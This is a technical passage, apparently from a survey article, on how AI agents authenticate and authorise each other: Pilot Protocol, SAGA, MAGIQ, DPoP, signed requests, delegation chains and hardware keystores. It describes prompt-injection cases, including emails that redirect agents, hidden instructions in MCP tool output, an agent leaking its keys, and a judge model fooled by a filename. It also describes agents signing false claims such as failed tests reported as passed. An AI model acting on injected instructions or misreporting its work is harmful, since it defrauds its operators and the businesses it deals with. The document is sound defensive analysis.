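Two days later Pilot Protocol announced 30 new networks for open data, including one called "science". Any agent may join them without a handshake and talk to the other members. Under the draft's rules, E could join "science", list its members, look up their internet addresses and get automatic approval from each of them. A freight agent that joins to read a weather feed is therefore no longer private towards anyone else who joins, though the developers may want this for a network that shares public data.

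Revocation is also less effective on such a network. If B revokes E while both are still members, E can ask again and qualify for automatic approval, unless the software has a block list that the draft doesn't mention. Without one, B could keep E from reconnecting only by leaving the network or getting an administrator to remove E.

### The study of 626 agents

The registry's operator can see who has approved whom without reading any messages. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed these records as they stood on 11 February 2026, when the network had 626 agents. Calin developed the protocol and is the same person as Teodor, who wrote the draft. Calin's company, Vulture Labs, runs the network.

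There were 1,567 trust links between distinct agents, a mean of 5.01 per agent, and 401 agents (64%) had a link with themselves. The largest connected group contained 412 agents (65.8%), while 66 agents had no link to any other. Calin's breakdown of the smaller groups leaves 56 agents unaccounted for. Many links were between agents with neighbouring addresses. The registry assigns addresses in order, so neighbours had joined at about the same time.

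Calin interprets the network as a society that no human designed. On this account, most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and hundreds of them found Pilot, installed it and chose whom to trust without human direction.

Setup scripts would explain much of the data more simply. An agent gains nothing by trusting itself, but a script that sends requests to every agent on a list, including the one it runs on, would link that agent to itself. Calin also suggests this explanation. A script that starts several agents and connects them would also link neighbouring addresses. Three of the ten agents with the most links had consecutive addresses, ending in 03E7, 03E8 and 03E9.

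Calin also found that an agent's contacts were often linked to each other. This clustering measured 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 47 times the value for a random network of the same size. A script can also produce clustering like this without any agent choosing its contacts. If each new agent linked to the two that registered just before it, the clustering would be about 0.5.

The hubs are harder to explain this way, since one agent had 39 links. That agent may have been popular or on a default list of contacts. Shared networks can't explain any of the links, because only the main network existed at the time.

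In April 2026 Pilot Protocol published 60 scripts of this kind, each starting three to five agents "with trust handshakes already wired". They came too late to explain the February data, and the changelog doesn't show whether similar scripts existed earlier.

Calin's evidence for autonomy comes from outside the data. People had deployed a minority of the agents by hand, and Calin writes that these can't be told apart from the rest in the records. The snapshot has no timestamps, written reasons or refused requests, any of which would help to settle whether the agents acted autonomously. Agents that judged strangers should have turned some down. On the published evidence, scripts probably created a large share of the links, and nothing shows that any particular agent assessed another before approving it.

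### SAGA's contact policies

In Pilot, B's side usually decides after A has asked. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system in which users decide in advance. Each user writes a contact policy for their agent, and a central service called the Provider enforces it. The freight company's policy for B might contain these lines:

| Who may contact B | Budget |
|---|---|
| `alice@wholesaler.example:ordering` | 15 |
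| `*@wholesaler.example:ordering` | 10 |
| `*@wholesaler.example:*` | 25 |

A star matches anything. Alice's ordering agent matches all three lines, and the Provider applies the most specific one, so the agent's budget is 15. An agent that matches no line can't contact B. The freight company can also block a particular agent by giving it a budget of −1.

The budget counts one-time keys. When the freight company registers B, it generates a batch of X25519 key pairs, signs the public halves and uploads them to the Provider. B keeps the private halves. If A is Alice's ordering agent, contact works as follows:

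1. A asks the Provider for permission to contact B.
2. The Provider checks B's policy and A's remaining budget. It then sends A B's internet address, certificates and one of B's one-time public keys, and lowers A's budget by one.
3. A verifies the freight company's signatures on this information and opens a mutual TLS connection to B.
4. A sends B the one-time key, along with the Provider's signature on A's own registration.
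5. Both sides derive the same secret key by Diffie–Hellman. A uses the private half of a long-term access key and B's one-time public key, while B uses the one-time private half and A's public access key.
6. B creates a token that contains a nonce, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and A's public access key. It encrypts the token with the secret key and sends it to A.
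7. A attaches the token to every request. When the token expires or runs out of requests, A has to go back to the Provider for another one-time key.

If B allows ten requests per token, a budget of 15 keys lets A send at most 150 requests before the freight company has to renew the budget. The Provider takes no part in the conversation between the agents.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of hostile agent. Seven failed, including one that presented another agent's token and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and B accepted its requests until the token ran out. SAGA can limit how much an approved agent does, but it can't detect whether the agent's requests are harmful.

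*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, NDSS 2026) reports machine-checked proofs, made with ProVerif and Verifpal, that agent registration is authenticated and that communication between agents is authenticated and secret. The proofs assume an attacker who can intercept and invent any message but can't break the cryptography. As Avizheh and colleagues point out, SAGA has no formal security model for defining and enforcing policies, so no proof shows that an agent can't exceed its budget.

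SAGA also assumes that the Provider follows the rules, although it may try to learn from the data it sees. An outside service has to verify that each user is a real person, so that agents can't register more agents. Every agent needs a public internet address, which rules out many of the machines behind office routers that Pilot can reach. SAGA lists as a non-goal defending against prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in an agent's input.

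The time SAGA adds depends mainly on how often A has to go back to the Provider. For m requests, with Q requests allowed per token, it is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms of cryptography) × m/Q

with m/Q rounded up. In tests with the two agents and the Provider on three continents and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, or less than 0.6%. The AI models accounted for nearly all the rest. Larger tokens would save time but let a hijacked agent do more before it needs permission again.

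### MAGIQ's message budgets

MAGIQ, which Avizheh and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps SAGA's Provider but can resist an attacker with a quantum computer. It also lets a user set more limits on their agent than SAGA does: which agents it may contact, which may contact it, how many sessions it may have with each, how many messages it may send in a session, and how long it may stay active.

The message limit uses a chain of hashes. Suppose the wholesaler allows A three messages to B. A hashes a secret value s₀ to get s₁, hashes s₁ to get s₂, and hashes s₂ to get s₃. The wholesaler's software signs s₃ and the number 3. A's first message carries s₂, which B hashes to check that the result is s₃. The second message carries s₁ and the third carries s₀. A then has no value left to send, so B rejects a fourth message. B can't work out the next value in advance, because hashes can't be reversed.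 Each hash also includes the session's number and B's name, so A can't use the same chain with another agent.

A session between A and B works like this:

1. A asks the Provider about B. The Provider checks both agents' policies and the number of sessions left, and then signs an authorisation that names both agents.
2. A sends B the authorisation, the signed end of its chain and a random value.
3. B checks the signatures, sets its own limits on messages and time, and replies with the signed end of its own chain and another random value.
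4. Both sides hash the two random values together to make a key, and use it to authenticate every later message.
5. Each message carries the sender's next chain value. The session ends when A closes it, the time runs out or either agent uses up its budget.

If the wholesaler allows 20 messages and the freight company allows 12, the limit is 12. A can also split one budget among several agents, for example to get quotes from three freight companies. The wholesaler's software then puts the ends of all three chains into a hash tree, like the ones in public key logs, and signs only the root.

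Avizheh and colleagues prove that MAGIQ both enforces these policies and protects the messages. Their proof uses universal composability, a method that compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that enforces every limit perfectly. They show that an attacker can do no more damage with the real protocol than with the trusted party, even when other protocols run at the same time.

The proof assumes ideal hash functions and unforgeable signatures. It also assumes an honest certificate authority, honest users, a Provider that follows the protocol and a reliable shared clock. Trusted hardware must protect the software that signs for each user. At least one of the two agents must be honest, because if both are hijacked, neither can be relied on to count the messages.

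The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. It therefore does not cover a malicious document that redirects A halfway through a session, although B would still count A's messages.

Avizheh and colleagues compared the cost with SAGA's:

| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent, user's side | 15 ms | 36 s |
| Data sent to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
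| Data sent per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Time added to a task, ten requests per session | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

Quantum-resistant certificates and signatures account for most of the extra data. Registration is slow because it uses XMSS, a signature scheme that prepares a large set of signing keys in advance and can use each only once. The software has to record which keys it has used. If an operator restores an old snapshot of the machine, this could also restore an old record. The software might then reuse a key, which could let an attacker forge signatures. Like enrolment in AgentDID, this registration suits only long-lived agents.

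### Expiry and compromised intermediaries

| | Pilot | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | B's operator, or the software if both asked or share a network | B's user, in advance | Both users, in advance |
| When permission ends | When either side revokes it | When the token or budget runs out, or B's user blocks A | When either side's message, session or time budget runs out |
| What a compromised intermediary could do | Give out private addresses, alter reasons, replay requests, drop revocations | Exceed budgets, ignore blocks, refuse permitted contact | Authorise forbidden contact or refuse permitted contact, but not extend a signed message budget |

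The difference in expiry matters most after a theft. Suppose the earlier thief, who had an hour before anyone noticed, copied all of A's keys. Pilot's draft gives trust pairs no expiry date and no limit on traffic, so the thief can send B as many orders as the connection allows. In SAGA the thief gets at most the 150 requests in A's budget. In MAGIQ every new session needs a fresh signature from the wholesaler's software, which the thief can't produce with A's keys alone. If that software runs on A's machine, as it did in the tests, a thief who controls the machine may still be able to get a signature.

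In SAGA, blocking agent A stops A from getting new one-time keys. Syros and colleagues write that removing an agent from the contact list also stops it from using its current token, but the checks they list for each request don't include checking the contact list. B's software should therefore delete the token as well.

SAGA makes the strong assumption that its Provider is honest. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), Laws and two SAGA researchers, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, show that a compromised Provider can hand out extra one-time keys, silently discard a user's request to revoke an agent, and admit users without checking that they are real people. Running several copies of the Provider doesn't prevent this if the copies use Raft, the method suggested for SAGA, because Raft tolerates servers that crash but not servers that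 send false information.

A dishonest Provider can give out one-time keys from the uploaded batch but can't make more, because the freight company signs each key and only B has the private halves. This protection depends on the certificate authority being separate from the Provider. In the version that Syros and colleagues tested, the authority was part of the Provider, so an intruder who controlled both could issue false certificates and impersonate users, much as an intruder in Pilot's registry could substitute public keys.

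Laws and colleagues tested several defences. The strongest requires a large group of servers to agree on every decision, so that a few compromised servers can't change the result. It cut throughput for the most common requests to about 1% of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput, and having a few agents send test requests to check the Provider's answers kept about 85%. However, these two methods detect misconduct only after it has happened, when an unauthorised agent may already have reached B. A hybrid design uses the strongest defence only for the agents with the most privileges, with latency as low as twice SAGA's.

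## Tying access tokens and single requests to a key

SAGA and MAGIQ can tie permission to a key because both agents run the same software. Most agents instead reach other companies' services over ordinary HTTPS and prove they have permission with an access token. In OAuth, the usual framework for this, an authorisation server issues the token, a string of text that the agent sends with every request. Suppose the freight company's authorisation server gives A a one-hour token for booking collections. B's server accepts an order if the token is genuine, has not expired and covers bookings.

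An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. If E finds A's token in a log file, B's server can't tell E from A. TLS encrypts the token in transit, but the software at both ends handles it in plain text. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, list several ways tokens can leak, including Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the memory of many web servers. They also point out that a client has to disclose a token to a server to use it there, so a malicious server can try the token elsewhere. An issuer can restrict a token to one named server, but this has proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

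An attacker can use a hostile document to trick an agent into revealing its token, just as with a private key. But a stolen token is useless on its own if the server requires proof that the sender holds the private key tied to it.

### Certificate-bound tokens

In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues take that proof from the TLS handshake. A connects to the authorisation server with mutual TLS, and the server puts a SHA-256 hash of A's certificate into the token, in a field called x5t#S256. To use the token, A has to connect to B's server with mutual TLS and the same certificate. B's server gets the certificate from its TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the field. If they differ, it rejects the request with the error "invalid_token".

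A signs only the handshake, so single requests need no extra signing. E can copy the token but can't complete a handshake with A's certificate. B's server only needs to check that the certificate is the one A used to get the token. It doesn't need to check who issued it, so A can use a self-signed certificate.

The token stops working when A replaces its certificate. With SPIFFE's short-lived certificates, A would need a new token about every half hour. Another difficulty is that many companies decrypt TLS at a load balancer, so B's application never sees A's handshake. Campbell and colleagues let each company decide how the load balancer passes the certificate on. If the load balancer uses an HTTP header, it must delete any such header that arrives from outside. Otherwise E could send A's certificate, which is not secret, in that header.

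### One DPoP request, field by field

With DPoP, A's software makes a key pair and uses it to sign a short statement, called a proof, for every request. The proof goes in an HTTP header, so DPoP also works for clients that can't easily use TLS certificates. A sends the first proof to the authorisation server, which ties the token to A's public key, usually by putting a hash of the key in the token.

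Suppose A places its pallet order at 10:00 UTC on Tuesday 1 December 2026, by sending a POST request to `https://api.freight.example/collections`. The request carries the token and a new proof with these fields:

| Field | Value | What B's server checks |
|---|---|---|
| typ | dpop+jwt | A signed this as a DPoP proof and not for some other purpose |
| alg | ES256 | The server accepts this public-key signature algorithm |
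| jwk | A's public key | The proof's signature is valid under this key, and the token is tied to the same key |
| jti | A random string | No earlier proof had the same string (optional) |
| htm | POST | The request uses this method |
| htu | `https://api.freight.example/collections` | The request came to this address |
| iat | 1796119200, which is 10:00 in Unix time | The proof is recent, at most seconds or minutes old |
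| ath | SHA-256 hash of the token | The hash matches the token in the request |
| nonce | A string that B's server sent earlier | The string is one that the server issued recently (only if the server uses nonces) |

Anyone can make a valid proof with their own key, since the proof includes the public key. This doesn't help E, because A's token is tied to A's key. If A mistakenly sends its order to a malicious server, that server gets a token and a proof, but B's server will refuse the proof because it contains the malicious server's address.

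Someone who copies both the token and a fresh proof for B's server can send them again to the same address. The server can prevent this by remembering each proof's jti value until that proof expires. A service that receives 1,000 requests a second and accepts proofs for two minutes would have to remember 120,000 values at a time and share them among all its machines. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible.

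An attacker who controls A's machine for a minute can also sign proofs dated several hours ahead and use them later from another machine. The ath field limits these proofs to the lifetime of the current token. A nonce from the server is a stronger defence, because the attacker can't predict future nonces.

DPoP does not sign the body of the request, most of its headers or the part of the address after a question mark. Fett and colleagues left these out to keep the scheme simple and rely on TLS to protect them. If a gateway decrypts the traffic between A and B, it can change forty pallets to ninety and the proof will still be valid. A server that doesn't support DPoP will usually accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, so the token is protected only on servers that enforce DPoP.

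### Signing the request itself

Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *HTTP Message Signatures*, let the sender sign the parts of a request that matter. Signing the raw bytes would not work, because HTTP allows proxies to reorder headers or convert the message to another version of the protocol. The sender instead lists the parts it wants to cover, and both sides build the same text from their own copies of the request. For the pallet order, the text might look like this:

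```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.freight.example
"@path": /collections
"authorization": (A's access token)
"content-digest": (SHA-256 hash of the body)
"@signature-params": (the list of parts above);created=1796119200;keyid="agent-a"
```

A signs this text and sends the signature and the list in two headers. B's server rebuilds the text, looks up the key called "agent-a" and verifies the signature. It then has to hash the body and compare the result with the content-digest header, because the signature covers the body only through that hash. It also has to check that the list includes everything it needs signed, because a valid signature that covers only the method leaves the rest of the request unprotected.

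The standard leaves each application to decide which parts to sign and where to get the keys. A draft that the IETF (2026) circulated in July uses these signatures to bind OAuth tokens to a client's key.

The table compares the methods. The last column applies when A's signature covers the token and the body's hash, and the token is tied to A's key.

| What the attacker does | Bearer token | Certificate-bound token | DPoP | Signed request |
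|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the token | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Copies a whole recent request and resends it | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds until the proof expires, even with a different body, unless the server tracks used proofs | Succeeds with the same body until the signature is too old, unless the server tracks used signatures |
| Controls a gateway and changes the order | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
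| Copies the token and A's private key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

### Web Bot Auth

These methods assume that B already knows A's key or has an authorisation server that A can use. An agent that reads thousands of websites has no such arrangement with most of them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for it to identify itself anyway, known as Web Bot Auth:

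1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at an HTTPS address, such as a fixed path on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request and puts the address in a header called Signature-Agent.
3. The website downloads the keys from that address, or uses a stored copy, and verifies the signature.

The address identifies the agent, so the operator can replace a key without losing the agent's reputation. Anyone can write someone else's address in a header, so a website must not rely on an address until it has linked that address to the key that verifies the request.

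The signature must cover at least the website's host name or the full address of the request, so that a signature for one site is not valid on another site. If it covers only the host name, someone who copies it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows only that a holder of a published key signed the covered parts of the message. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and each website decides how to treat other agents.

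### Channel binding

A DPoP proof or a signed request is valid on any connection, so an attacker who copies one can use it from their own machine until it expires. Channel binding prevents this by including a value unique to the connection in the signed data.

TLS can supply such a value. After a handshake, both ends hold the same secrets, and a function called the exporter turns them into, say, 32 bytes. Each side computes the value itself, so neither needs to send it. A second connection between the same two machines has different secrets and therefore a different value.

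Suppose A connects to E, believing E is a freight broker, and E opens its own connection to B. The exporter gives a value starting with 7c on the first connection and one starting with 19 on the second. A signs the 7c value to identify itself, and E passes the signature on to B. B's software computes the 19 value and rejects the signature because it covers a different value. E can't make the two values match, because both ends contribute fresh randomness to each handshake. Signing both ephemeral keys in a handshake stops a relay for the same reason.

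Channel binding also blocks honest intermediaries. A load balancer that decrypts TLS creates two connections, just as E does, so B's application detects the same mismatch. A also has to sign again whenever it reconnects.

### Valid credentials in the wrong combination

When software checks several credentials one by one, each can be valid even though they come from different sessions or tasks. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) calls the result context diversion.

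Suppose the freight company accepts large orders only from machines with a recent attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of the software they run. A thief copies A's private key, its token and an attestation that A's machine produced ten minutes ago, then connects to B from a laptop. The token is genuine, and the proof of identity is valid because the thief can sign the exported value of the laptop's connection with A's key. The attestation is also genuine, but it describes A's machine. If B's software checks the three separately, it accepts an order from a laptop that nobody has attested.

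Okutomi's acceptance rule requires the token, the proof of possession, the connection, the freshness and replay checks, any required attestation and the receiver's own policy to "all identify the same intended interaction". The receiver decides what that interaction is. B's software must not take the expected task or customer from a description the caller supplies.

To enforce this, the attestation must contain a value derived from the current connection's exported value and the public key used on that connection. The thief's copy contains a value from an earlier connection, so B rejects it.

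The exported value also depends on the task, because both sides feed the exporter a list that includes the token's hash, the intended recipient, the task, the target and a one-time nonce from B. If A requests a quote and then cancels a booking over the same connection, the proof for the quote won't work for the cancellation.

Okutomi's draft leaves message formats to other specifications, so two companies can't connect their agents by following it alone. It provides a useful list of cases that software should reject, but no measurements of how often real systems accept them.

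### Requests that pass through several hands

Suppose Alice, who works for the wholesaler, asks an orchestrator (an agent that divides work among other agents) to arrange the collection. The orchestrator gives the job to A, which sends the order to B through the wholesaler's gateway. Even with mutual TLS on every connection, B can verify the gateway but not A, the orchestrator or Alice. As Backman and colleagues note, TLS protects a message only over a single connection.

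A signed request solves the gateway problem, because A's signature stays valid when the gateway forwards the order. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) applies this to programs that call one another through TLS proxies and load balancers. The gateway can also add its own signature. *Signing the Agentic Web*, an introduction by the software vendor wolfSSL, describes several signatures on one request as a chain of custody. But independent signatures don't show who acted first, so the gateway's signature should also cover A's.

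The orchestrator is harder to deal with because it doesn't forward Alice's request. Its model reads the request and writes a new one, which Alice never signed. B needs a delegation chain, a series of signed grants in which each party passes on part of its permission. Alice might allow the orchestrator to spend €5,000 on freight this week, and the orchestrator might allow A to book one collection of up to forty pallets. For every link, B's software has to check that:

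- the signature is valid and the grant has not expired or been revoked
- the signer is the party named in the previous link
- the new permission is no wider than the previous one

B then checks that the last key in the chain signed the order. If a hostile email leads A to ask for ninety pallets, B can refuse because the grant allows only forty. If the email reached the orchestrator first, the orchestrator might grant A permission for ninety, and the chain would be valid as long as the price stayed under Alice's limit.

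OAuth has a partial substitute called token exchange, in which an agent swaps its token for a new one that records who is acting for whom. B then relies on the authorisation server's record of the delegation chain and can't verify each step itself. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth works well for one step of delegation but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several steps.

Okutomi adds that each agent in a chain needs its own key, and that having a copy of another agent's private key does not count as permission from that agent. Separate keys don't help if the orchestrator created A and kept a copy of A's key.

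Today's signatures add little data to a request. The signing headers in wolfSSL's example add about 300 bytes, and a second signature of the same kind would add about 200 more. A DPoP proof in Fett and colleagues' specification is 524 characters long. A delegation chain adds perhaps 500 bytes per link. Verifying an Ed25519 signature takes well under a millisecond, so fetching keys and checking for revocation probably cause most of the delay.

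Alice's case involves four signatures: two on the grants, one from A and one from the gateway. With ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme, they would take up about 13 KB as text, more than the 8 KB of headers that some web servers accept by default.

### A formal analysis of combined protocols

Agents often use one protocol to reach tools and another to reach other agents, with software in between that copies data across. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, tested whether security survives that step. They studied five protocols:

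- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data
- A2A
- the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which identifies agents by DIDs
- the Agent Communication Protocol, now archived
- the Agent Client Protocol, which gives programs access to coding agents

Their system, AgentThread, turns the text of a specification into a model in TLA+, a language that describes software as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then tries possible sequences of steps, up to 12 operations in this study, and reports any that break a given property. Where possible, AgentThread replays those sequences against real software. Zheng and colleagues assumed that the connections were secure.

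Five protocols were each checked for 11 properties, including whether the protocol verifies identities, cancels old credentials, stops agents from passing on more permission than they received, asks for consent and records what happened. Of the 55 results, 35 were failures, 10 were passes and 10 were either not applicable or unchecked. In MCP, for instance, a credential can remain valid after its session ends. In A2A, an agent can pass on more permission than it received because the specification sets no limit.

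Zheng and colleagues then modelled eight pairings and tested 43 security requirements, 30 of which failed. In one failure, a tool reached through MCP returns text with a hidden instruction. The connecting software passes the text to an A2A agent and gives that agent more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's logs show the whole sequence. The two pairings that included ANP each failed three of four requirements, even though ANP verifies every agent's identity.

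Not all 30 failures are proven vulnerabilities, because many of the requirements are things Zheng and colleagues think protocols should do but the specifications don't include. They count a failure as a violation only if the specification makes the requirement mandatory. The clearest case is MCP, which requires servers to sanitise tool output, but its official software development kit let all five of the researchers' test attacks through unchanged.

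The study's 80 tests on real software covered only two of the eight pairings: two MCP servers together, and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. The paper's count of 12 confirmed single-protocol failures may be too low, because its summary of the software tests lists more.

Zheng and colleagues report no replies or fixes from the protocols' developers. They expect failures between protocols to be hard to fix, because neither protocol's developers are responsible for the software that connects them.

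### Where the standards stand

| Work | IETF group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound tokens | OAuth | Proposed standard since 2020 |
| DPoP | OAuth | Proposed standard since September 2023 |
| HTTP Message Signatures | HTTP | Proposed standard since February 2024 |
| Binding tokens with HTTP signatures | OAuth | Draft of 28 July 2026 |
| HTTP signatures between programs | WIMSE, which works on identity for running software | Working-group draft; Sheffer (2026) circulated revision 03 in April |
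| Web Bot Auth | Web Bot Auth | Working-group draft of 1 September 2026 |
| Okutomi's acceptance rule | None | One person's draft, due to expire on 31 January 2027 |

The agent protocols themselves require less. The November 2025 version of MCP makes authorisation optional. Servers that use authorisation over HTTP follow OAuth 2.1 and accept bearer tokens, but they must reject tokens issued for another server and must not pass a client's token on to other services. A2A callers authenticate with a method listed in the agent's card, such as API keys, OAuth or mutual TLS, because a signature on the card doesn't identify the caller.

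Neither protocol requires tokens to be tied to a key. Developers can add DPoP or certificate-bound tokens if both the authorisation server and the receiving service support them. When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, the companies still have to agree on their own format and rules for it.

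## What a valid signature leaves unknown about the agent

Bound tokens and delegation chains both rely on signatures, and verifying a signature gives B little information about what produced it. A completed signed handshake shows that some process able to use A's private key took part. That process does not need to hold the key, because another program can sign for it.

### Any program that can reach Pilot's socket

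In Pilot, the daemon signs on the agent's behalf. The agent reaches the daemon through a Unix domain socket, a connection point that appears on the machine as a file. In Teodor's draft, only the user account that owns the file may open it, and the daemon treats every program that opens it as the local agent. The list of commands has no login command.

Suppose an employee installs a spreadsheet add-on under the same account as A. The add-on can open the socket, make the daemon connect to B, and order ninety pallets. The daemon runs the handshake with A's key, and B's software finds A among its trust pairs and accepts the order. The add-on could also use the socket to request a trust pair with E or delete A's registration. Teodor acknowledges that anyone who gains access to the socket can impersonate the agent.

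Teodor recommends running the daemon under a dedicated user account. With the permissions in the draft, the agent has to run under that account too, or it can't open the socket. This keeps the add-on out but lets the agent read the private key file. An operator could instead give the agent its own account and let a shared group open the socket. That would protect the key file, but any program in the agent's account could still send orders as A.

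Pilot's optional gateway may let more programs use A's identity. It gives each remote agent a local address, such as 10.4.0.1, and forwards TCP connections through the daemon so that ordinary programs can reach the overlay. File permissions don't apply to TCP connections, and the draft describes no login for the gateway. Unless the operator adds a firewall rule, a program running under any account on the machine can probably connect to B through the gateway and appear as A.

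### Copies, changed models and unknown operators

Suppose the wholesaler restores yesterday's backup of A on a second server while the original is still running. Both copies can sign as A, and B's software treats them as one agent. The restored copy has no record of the order the original placed this morning, so it may place the order again. In Pilot, the two copies would also share a node ID.

The operator can replace A's model, or edit the standing instructions the model reads before each task, without changing the key. If A calls a model through an online service, the service's owner can change the model without telling the wholesaler. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid DID and a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model. SPIFFE identifies the machine or container but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that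 determine its behaviour.

Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance over time with what its declared model should achieve. This might expose a much weaker substitute, but it would probably miss a model altered to treat one customer badly, because its average performance would hardly change.

An agent's description of itself is no more reliable. In Calin's February data, 362 of the 626 agents listed capabilities such as "analytics" or "code-review", and the network checked none of these claims. The other 264 listed no capabilities, including the agent with the most trust links.

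The same data doesn't show how many people or companies are behind the 626 keys. One operator can easily create many keys and make them look like independent agents, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If the freight company accepts a new customer whenever five other agents vouch for it, E's operator can register five agents to do the vouching. Every signature would be genuine, so checking signatures more carefully wouldn't help. Reputation scores have the same weakness. Pilot's draft includes a score that rises or falls with how efficiently an agent completes tasks, and an operator with twenty agents could have them complete tasks for one another to raise their scores.

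### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

An agent with the right key, model and operator can still follow instructions hidden in an email. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites a case from early 2026 in which one malicious email led OpenClaw to leak its private keys in under five minutes. OpenClaw is the agent framework that most of Calin's agents ran on.

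A hardware keystore prevents that leak. It is a chip or separate device that generates the private key internally and returns only signatures. Programs refer to the key by a number that works only in the current session, so the agent has no key file to send if an attacker tells it to.

The agent still has to be able to request signatures. If an email gets A to order ninety pallets, A's software sends the order to the keystore through its usual session, and the keystore signs it. The keystore receives only the bytes to sign and a valid request, neither of which shows whether the wholesaler or the email's author wanted the order signed. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority can get it to use its own authority for them.

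Sambrook and Sovio put a layer of checks between the agent and the keystore. For the pallet order, it would work like this:

1. Before A reads anything from outside, the wholesaler's software opens a session modelled on SAGA's. It fixes the exact text of the user's request, the tools A may use and the number of signatures A may request. A can't change any of these later.
2. If the wholesaler already knows the final order, its software also registers the order's SHA-256 hash. A has no access to the command that does this.
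3. When A requests a signature, the software checks the tool, the number of signatures so far and the hash. An order for ninety pallets has a different hash, so the software refuses it.
4. A second AI model, the judge, compares the user's request with a short description of the operation, such as the tool, file name and file size. The judge never sees the document's text, so instructions in the text can't influence it.
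5. A person has to approve the request if the wholesaler registered no hash, if A has fetched a web page during the session, or if the judge is unsure.
6. The keystore signs.

The main test ran 12 attack scenarios four times each on three models that tend to follow injected instructions, for 144 trials. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of trials without the checks and in none with them. In the unprotected trials that tried to get the wrong document signed, 22.2% of attacks succeeded even though the key was in a keystore (a software emulation), so moving the key into hardware is not enough. In a separate test of the session, all 80 attempts to replay a handshake, alter a token, change the stored request or exceed the signature limit failed. With the checks on, the models also completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

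The result of zero was almost certain in advance because the operator had registered the correct document's hash in every protected trial, so the trials without a registered hash are more informative. With the judge as the only defence, all 60 attempts to replace `contract.txt` with `appendix_b.txt` failed. When the attacker's file was named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. The attack succeeded in 80.0% of trials on one model and 66.7% on the other, about as often as with no judge.

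Requiring human approval brought success back to zero, but nobody answered the requests in that test, and the software counted each as a refusal when it expired. The test shows that harmful requests reach a person, but it doesn't show whether that person would notice anything wrong. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and Sambrook and Sovio's prototype doesn't limit how many it sends.

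The judge also makes signing slow. A signature takes just over a second, and one judge handles fewer than one request per second. That is fast enough for signing contracts and software releases, but not for DPoP, which needs a signature for every web request.

### Evidence for what an agent claims

A misled agent can also sign false statements. Agent A might tell agent B that Alice approved the order for ninety pallets, and the signature would show only that the statement came from A. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages that requires a claim to come with records the agent didn't write.

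In PCM, a separate service called the signer holds the signing keys instead of the agent. The signer records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't edit, built as a hash tree like the public logs of keys. Each result is marked as coming from either the agent or an executor, a program that ran the tool for the agent. When A sends B a message, it attaches the records that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message. B's software checks it offline and classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven.

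The first version covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved a tool call, that the agent reached a particular host, and that it wrote a particular file. Approvals were harder to handle than expected because agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite the approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the question she answered, and the tool call it was about. B can also require the approved call to match the current request.

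Ghosh tested the design on 926 messages from real runs of the signer. In these runs, test suites ran, programs fetched pages from a local server and wrote files, and approvers answered requests. Of the messages, 712 contained lies, in 16 classes, including invented events, failed tests reported as passes, records taken from another run, replayed old messages and widened permissions. The other 214 were honest messages, copies of honest messages with the evidence removed or weakened, and true statements in unusual encodings. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened on the machine, such as the result of the latest test run, rather than by any verifier's verdict.

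Ghosh also modelled what six deployed protocols would let B check:

| Protocol | What B can check | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | The signature on the sender's card | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 (98.6%) |
| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks | The sender's signature, its age and its nonce | 682 (95.8%) |
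| SCITT | Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 (77.2%) |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed permission for a purchase | 509 (71.5%) |
| AP2 | Signed permission for a purchase | 504 (70.8%) |
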